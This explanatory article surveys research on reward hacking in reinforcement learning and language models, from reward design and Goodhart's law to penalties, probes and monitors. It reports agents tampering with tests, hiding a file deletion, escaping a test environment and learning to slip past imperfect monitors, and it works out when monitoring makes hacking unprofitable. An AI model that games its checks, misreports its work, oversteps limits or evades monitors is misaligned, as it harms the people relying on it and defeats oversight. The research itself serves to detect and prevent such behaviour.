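Most reward functions come from trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. They also studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty, so drinking is a means to eating. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

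Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rankings barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order. One function did poorly at a discount factor of 0.99 and very well at 0.8. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. With another function, agents trained by one algorithm spent a total of about 232,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while agents trained by a different algorithm spent about 107.

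Next, they gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The participants counted as experts because they had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry.

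Many of the participants' reward functions were wrong even in this tiny game. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions had the right optimal policy. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did. A designer who tested only the easy layout could easily miss the error.

Overfitting was common as well. The researchers looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a function that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms in favour of one that scored about 1,000.

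The participants thought aloud, which shows where many of the errors came from. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so a modest reward collected at every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned anything like this.

One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Another participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water, but still gave 0.5 for that state. This reward function failed when the food was in the opposite corner.

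## Why imperfect rewards can be exploited

The people who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty had to choose only four numbers, and many still chose badly. A reward function for driving a car or answering questions has to cover far more. In practice, designers use a proxy reward in place of the true reward, which would measure everything they care about but which nobody can write down. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it while failing the intended task, as when bonuses kept agents pacing in front of their goal. Designers can fix such flaws one at a time, but it would be better to know in advance which proxy rewards are safe to optimise.

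### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. If J stands for expected return, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Neither policy has to be optimal. The definition is this strict because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through.

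Their example is a robot that gets a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

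In the first row, leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe because the proxy never gives a higher reward for a worse result, even though it doesn't measure whether the robot cleans the kitchen. Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable. Roughly, omitting things from a proxy is safe only if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. The last two rows show that ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are.

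Even the safe rows are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen but cleans the attic at random, nine times out of ten. With the rewards in the first row, its expected proxy reward is 0.9 and its expected true reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

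Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same under it.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. Write F(s, a) for this expected count, with later visits discounted. Then

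J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Return is linear in these counts, so policies with equal return under one reward lie on a flat sheet. If two rewards rank policies differently, their sheets either cross or are parallel, with the two returns increasing in opposite directions. In both cases, some directions raise one return while lowering the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so from any point inside it, training can move a little in any direction, including one that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

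Restricting the policies can avoid this problem, but some natural restrictions don't help. Allowing only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only those that act almost deterministically, still leaves a solid region of policies. Allowing only a finite set does help: as long as two of its policies differ in their visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward until two policies that used to differ in value first tie produces such a proxy. It no longer ranks one of those policies above the other, but it doesn't reverse any ranking. The robot that either cleans a room or leaves it has only eight policies, which is why some of its proxies are safe. Ordinary training adjusts probabilities continuously, so this result seems more useful for choosing among a few finished policies than for training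 one.

A reward can be hackable even if training never leads to hacking. A policy that solves climate change would earn a low dishwashing reward and a high true reward, which is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes won't stumble on that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and they suggest accounting for how likely training is to reach each policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

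### What more optimisation does

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the same geometry. The solid region of policies has flat walls, since a policy that spends more time in some states must spend less in others. Each reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the policy reaches a wall. The policy then moves along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

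For example, a student can raise an exam score by understanding the subject or by memorising old answers. The exam rewards the sum of understanding and memorising, but the teacher cares only about understanding, so the angle between the exam's reward and the teacher's is 45 degrees. A unit of memorising takes half as much effort as a unit of understanding, and the student has enough effort for one unit of understanding.

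| Stage | Understanding | Memorising | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfway through the swap | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Highest score | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At first, the student improves at both understanding and memorising. Once the student has no effort to spare, the only way to raise the score further is to give up one unit of understanding for two of memorising. If memorising took twice as much effort as understanding, the student would instead give up memorising for understanding, and understanding would keep rising. The same imperfect measure can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on which trade-offs are possible.

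Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a proxy affects the true reward in small grids, trees and random environments, using pairs of randomly generated rewards and 30,400 combinations in total. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. The effect is therefore common in artificial tasks, but this figure doesn't estimate how often real designers' rewards would fail, because designers don't pick their rewards at random.

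They also derived a rule for when to stop. The developer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector)

In the student example, θ is 45 degrees, so the right side is 1. The left side is 1.41 until the effort runs out, then falls to 0.45 during the swap, so the rule stops the student with 0.67 units of understanding. A teacher who wrongly assumed that θ was below 18 degrees would let the swap go ahead.

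The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall. The rule also requires visit counts, which are difficult to estimate in large environments.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually let training continue but penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

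E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score that a learned reward model gives response y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and β weights the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered. An authoritative tone or neat formatting can dominate the scores of such responses.

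Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, develop this idea into a definition and a guarantee. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only in situations that a trusted base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds are associated with shorter journeys. When the autonomous cars optimised speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

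If the correlation is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The formula measures each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If χ² exceeds about 5.3, the formula no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. The guarantee also does not cover any policy that does something the base policy never does.

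This result determines the choice of penalty, which is √χ² multiplied by the weight σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways.

Comparing only a policy's actions with those of the base policy can miss harmful changes in the situations the agent ends up in. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions. But the small changes added up, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Comparing situations as well as actions makes a difference for agents that take many steps, but the two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response.

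χ² also penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the base policy gives a nonsensical response once in a million times and the new policy gives it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 1, which a modest gain in score can outweigh, but √χ² is about 100.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last two columns show results with the usual KL penalty on actions and the χ² penalty on states and actions, respectively. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

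| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every unpenalised agent did worse than the base policy, and the χ² penalty prevented this in all five tasks. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a developer could not measure directly. Restraining agents this way also limits how much they improve. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, far better than any penalised agent.

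This drawback is unavoidable when the best policy is itself far from the trusted one. Suppose the trusted policy earns an observed reward of 10, the best policy earns 20 at a distance of 5, and a hacking policy earns 100 at a distance of 6. The best policy beats the trusted one only if the penalty weight is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 80, so no weight makes it score highest.

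Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four gridworlds. They estimated the rewards and distances of a trusted, a hacking and a near-ideal policy, then looked for a weight on distance that would rank the near-ideal policy first. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such weight existed in any of ten runs. In the other three gridworlds, one existed in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the gridworld, the divergence used to measure distance, and how they turned the agent's value estimates into a policy.

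### Screening experiences by current values

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a trusted policy. Modification-Considering Value Learning decides which experiences an agent may learn from. An experience here is a single step: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model, which predicts rewards, and Q-values, which estimate returns. The method works as follows:

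1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience for training.
2. Otherwise, the program copies the agent and trains two versions for the same number of updates, usually 5,000 in the gridworlds. One version learns from the new experience and the other doesn't.
3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them using the agent's current reward model and Q-values.
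4. If the version with the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise, the program discards it and restarts the episode.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is the predicted reward along the way plus the estimated value of the final position:

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n)

In the game Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5. An agent that keeps returning to this cell moves the box down. When the agent first collects the 5, the reward is much higher than the reward model predicted, which triggers the check. A version of the agent trained on this experience learns to exploit the cell. The current reward model still rewards only moving the box up, so this version scores lower and the method discards the experience. In a variant where the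 agent could collect the 5 without moving the box down, the method kept the experience and the agent learned the best policy.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in seven tasks, each with a flaw in the reward:

| Task | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | The faulty cell at the bottom |
| Absent Supervisor | The reward penalises a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
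| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the arm's tip in a certain spot pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Running fast with the front close to the ground pays a bonus |

Ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws in the reward. In all seven tasks, agents using the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the three robot tasks.

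The forecast must cover enough updates for the new experience to change the policy. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the hack. Replacing the suspicious reward with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the experience, because the penalised examples stayed in the training data and kept the forecasts from showing what a similar experience would lead to.

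The protection depends on an initial set of experiences without any hacking. In the robot tasks, random movements provided these because they rarely trigger the flaws. In the gridworlds, the researchers had to build versions without the flaw. With no initial training, the method did no better than an ordinary agent, though 300 steps of initial training were enough in Box Moving. In Tomato Watering, the simulation also had to track which tomatoes were really wet.

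Much of the benefit may come from the initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and admitted every experience, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The screening step helped most clearly in Absent Supervisor, where agents with a frozen reward model started using the forbidden shortcut. The comparison in Tomato Watering was unfair because only the screened agents had the accurate simulation.

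In theory, if every score is within ε of the policy's true return, the method never accepts an experience whose forecast loses more than 2ε of true return, and never rejects one whose forecast gains more than 2ε. This guarantee offers no protection if the reward model already gives high scores to a flaw. For example, a boat-racing agent whose initial data rewarded collecting boosts would keep collecting boosts instead of finishing the race.

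For the same reason, the method could protect a proxy goal that came from a correct reward. Suppose the cheese was always in the corner in the mouse's initial data, and its reward model learned to value the corner. When the mouse first finds cheese elsewhere, it gets more reward than predicted. A policy trained on this experience would go to the corner less often, so it could score lower. In that case, the program would discard the experience that distinguishes getting the cheese from reaching the corner. Opryshko and colleagues warn more generally that a poorly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences.

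### How goblins spread

Large developers also reward behavior they didn't intend to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its language models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. The mentions increased again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language.

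The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without the personality. The personality's instructions explained part of this difference. OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs without them.

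OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. This was probably because the same weights produce responses with and without the personality, and nothing in training penalised goblins elsewhere. There was also a feedback loop, because developers use some of a model's outputs as examples in later training. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

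OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. The goblins were mostly harmless and easy to search for once someone had noticed the word. A subtler habit, such as overstating confidence, could spread in the same way and be harder to detect.

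### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, including one for reward hacking by AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

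Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines some of its figures with others from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
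| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Frequent cheating is avoidable on these tasks, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. The figures don't show which training methods made the difference or how often the models cheat in everyday use. Rare but serious cases can also occur even when rates are low. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

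Measured rates of cheating also depend on what evaluators can detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another language model to search for such cases and treats its results as lower bounds because the search may miss some.

The setting can affect how often agents cheat as much as the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.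 Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

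## Penalties for unwanted behaviour during training

Developers who know how an agent might misbehave can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does. This works only if the penalty is larger than the reward the behaviour earns and the training process can detect the behaviour. In a small simulation, the program records every action, so developers only have to make the penalty large enough.

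### Fixed penalties and limits

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot in a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Covering a patch and vacuuming it up both raise the count by 1, but the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. After training on the sensor reward, the robot covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

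Osei then subtracted 2 each time the robot covered a patch, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. A short calculation explains why this is enough. Every patch that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or on the robot, so over an episode

sensor gain = patches delivered + patches covered or still on the robot

If each covered or undelivered patch costs λ, the total reward before discounting is

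patches delivered + (1 − λ) · patches covered or still on the robot

With no penalty, hiding dirt earns as much as removing it. With λ = 1, hiding dirt earns nothing and the training reward equals the true reward. With λ = 2, the robot receives a net reward of −1 for every patch it hides.

The penalised robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The reported totals include one patch that the robot picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the robot's final policy as free of both tricks. Discounting may have contributed. The penalty for undelivered dirt comes only at the last step, and with Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 20 steps away is discounted to about 0.72, which is less than the 1 the robot earns for picking up the dirt.

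Osei also trained the robot on demonstrations, with half of each batch drawn from 20 episodes by an honest policy. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. The penalty removed the incentive for the wrong solution but did not by itself lead the robot to the right one, which takes a long sequence of steps that random exploration rarely finds. Osei tested only one layout, so it isn't clear how well the result carries over to others.

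Osei calls this method constrained, but the weight of the penalty stays at 2 throughout training. In a true constraint, the designer sets a limit ε on the average amount of unwanted behaviour, and the algorithm looks for a weight that enforces it. After each round of training, it applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (measured amount − ε))

where α is a step size. If the limit is 0.1, the measured amount is 0.5 and α is 0.5, λ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the behaviour falls below the limit, and then it relaxes.

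In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on language models trained with a flawed reward model. They first reconstructed the reward each model seemed to have learned by contrasting its answers with those of the model it started from. They then split this reward into features and used known examples of hacking to find which features inflated it. The fixed version subtracts a multiple of this hacking part from the rest of the reward. The self-adjusting version limits the hacking part, typically to 10–20% of its original level. A third version leaves the hacking part out.

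| Measure | Ordinary training | Hacking part left out | Fixed penalty | Self-adjusting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Removing the incentive to hack produced most of the improvement, and penalising hacking added a little more. The fixed and self-adjusting penalties performed almost identically.

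With a constraint, the designer chooses how much hacking to tolerate and doesn't have to guess which penalty will achieve it, but still has to choose α. *RedRFT* (2025) used a similar rule to limit gibberish while training a model to write prompts that provoke toxic answers. A badly chosen α made the weight oscillate severely, and training became unstable. The limit also applies only to the average, so a model could stay within it while hacking consistently on a few kinds of prompt.

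Both penalties in Beigi and colleagues' study require perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the form of hacking they target, so they can't target one that nobody has anticipated.

### The arithmetic of detection

In most realistic tasks, the training program can't directly check whether the agent cheated, so it relies on a monitor that flags suspected hacks but misses some actual ones.

Suppose that a successful hack earns 3. Honest work also earns 3 when it succeeds, which happens 35% of the time, so an honest attempt earns 1.05 on average. The monitor catches half of all hacks, and a caught hack earns −1. Hacking then earns

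0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.0

Honest work is slightly better. If the detection rate falls to 40%, hacking earns 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 and becomes clearly better than honest work. The two break even at a detection rate of about 49%.

A larger penalty lowers the detection rate developers need. If a caught hack earned −6, catching 22% of hacks would be enough. However, monitors also flag some honest answers, and a larger penalty punishes those more heavily too. Harder tasks require a higher detection rate. If honest work succeeded only 20% of the time, it would earn 0.6 on average, and with the original penalty the monitor would have to catch 60% of hacks.

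These averages don't show what happens on individual problems. Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a group contains seven honest failures, each with a reward of 0, and one hack that the monitor catches. If the penalty only reduces the hack's reward from 1 to 0.5, the hack is still the highest-scoring answer in the group, and training reinforces it. To discourage hacking on problems that the model can't solve, the penalty has to give a caught hack a lower reward than an honest failure.

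### Penalties, prompts and cleaner data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared penalties with other remedies in a setting where they could measure hacking exactly. A language model must use arithmetic to reach a target from a few numbers, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. The model earns a reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by changing the test or the target. The true reward is 1 if the solution is correct for the original puzzle and 0 otherwise.

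When reinforcement learning started directly from ordinary models, only two of eight learned to cheat. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which they trained models to imitate 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every answer that passed the test, including about 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this added step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, cheated on 96% of puzzles.

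Khalifa and colleagues tested their remedies on this model. The flat penalties reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Two prompts forbade tampering with the test, one mildly and one strictly. A third prompt described the loophole and invited the model to use it during training, and the researchers removed the invitation afterwards. This method, known as inoculation prompting, is meant to teach the model to hack only when it has permission. The last remedy was to remove the cheating examples before the imitation stage.

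| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Collapses as hacking spreads |
| Flat penalty | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Mild prohibition | Below 20% | About 0.4 |
| Strict prohibition | Below 20% | 0 |
| Permission during training | Nearly 100% with the permission, almost none without it | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Cheating examples removed | Near 0 | About 0.78, the highest |

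The strict prohibition shows why a low rate of hacking isn't enough. A useless model that neither cheats nor solves any tasks would have a hacking rate of zero.

Even with the largest flat penalty, a hack earned a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure. The highest-reward policy would therefore be to solve the puzzles the model can solve and cheat on the rest, which may be why the penalties reduced hacking without eliminating it. Their effect carried over to ordinary programming problems outside this training. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCodeDataset benchmark.

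Removing the examples worked best, but someone has to check that every example is correct once, before training. The penalty requires a check on every answer during training. Few tasks allow a check as reliable as the one in this environment, where a model can only hack by changing something it should have left alone, and a simple comparison of the files reveals the change.

### Penalties from a probe

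A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect shortcuts, such as rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected answers, while the model Qwen3-8B was still writing its code. The probe gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times this score. The table shows results from one series of experiments.

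| Weight λ | Reward for passing with a score of 1 | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The pattern fits the example of the group of eight answers. A penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect because a detected hack was still worth more than an honest failure. At a weight of 1, the two were worth about the same, and cheating fell substantially, then disappeared in these runs after further training. In a separate series, a weight of 2 reduced cheating to 2.4%, so the penalty doesn't have to be very large.

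"Honest" here means only that the solution passed the visible tests without a shortcut. With strong penalties, about 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty. Jiang and colleagues told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so the cheating rates without a penalty don't show how often models cheat under ordinary instructions.

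They found that a detector's performance depends on which examples it learns from. If the training data labels only successful hacks as hacks, a model's failed attempt to rewrite a test counts as innocent. In the setting where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained this way scored an attempted shortcut above an honest answer to the same problem only 13% to 65% of the time. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time. Failed attempts matter for a training penalty because they are often the first step towards successful ones.

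### Random errors and systematic errors

Jiang and colleagues' probe had learned from the same model doing the same kind of task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens with monitors that fit the task less closely. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with flawed rewards:

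| Task | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing only with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and number of facts, with the number counting double | Inventing facts |

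The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. On the programming task, they counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers in training, or if the model largely stopped giving correct answers. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run. The researchers then subtracted 3 from the reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer, but the model still hacked in most runs. One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from other datasets, and the other was a much larger language model that judged the answers.

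For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels, which record whether each answer was a hack. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

Part of the reason is the difference in average reward. With the 90% monitor, a hack earns 3.5 but receives a penalty of 3 nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.8. An honest attempt averages 1.25: it earns 0.5 for code that compiles and an average of 1.05 from its 35% chance of success, but loses an average of 0.3 to false alarms. The table extends this calculation to the other monitors, using the detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

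| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Hacking earns | Honest work earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge's accuracy was high mainly because it rarely flagged honest answers, but it missed a third of the hacks. The probe missed about half of them, so hacking raised the expected reward from the start. The 90% monitor therefore had an advantage unrelated to the randomness of its errors.

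The 70% monitor is a better test of randomness. It did at least as well as the judge, although by this calculation it should have done worse, since hacking earned far more reward than honest work under it.

Wong and colleagues explain that random errors contain no pattern a model could learn. A simulated monitor that catches 70% of hacks catches 70% of every kind of hack throughout training, but a real monitor misses some kinds more often than others. The hacks it misses keep their full reward, so training makes them more common, and the share of hacks the monitor catches falls even if the monitor stays the same. Language models can learn to escape detection in this way, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a penalty based on it will work.

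Better monitors reduced hacking. Four language models did about equally well as judges in a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking. Models trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, later solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the original judge. A probe also suppressed hacking when the researchers trained it on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task on somewhat easier problems. This fits the success of Jiang and colleagues' probe. But collecting these examples requires letting a model learn to hack first, which would be expensive for a large model.

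### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty on the programming task between half and twice the reward for a correct answer, and also varied how readily the monitor flagged answers. The model still learned to hack when penalties were light or infrequent. Stronger penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed hacking better.

In one version, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. When this penalty was set to twice the normal weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that had stopped solving problems. The average penalty had become almost as large as the reward for a correct answer, so avoiding the penalty mattered about as much as being right.

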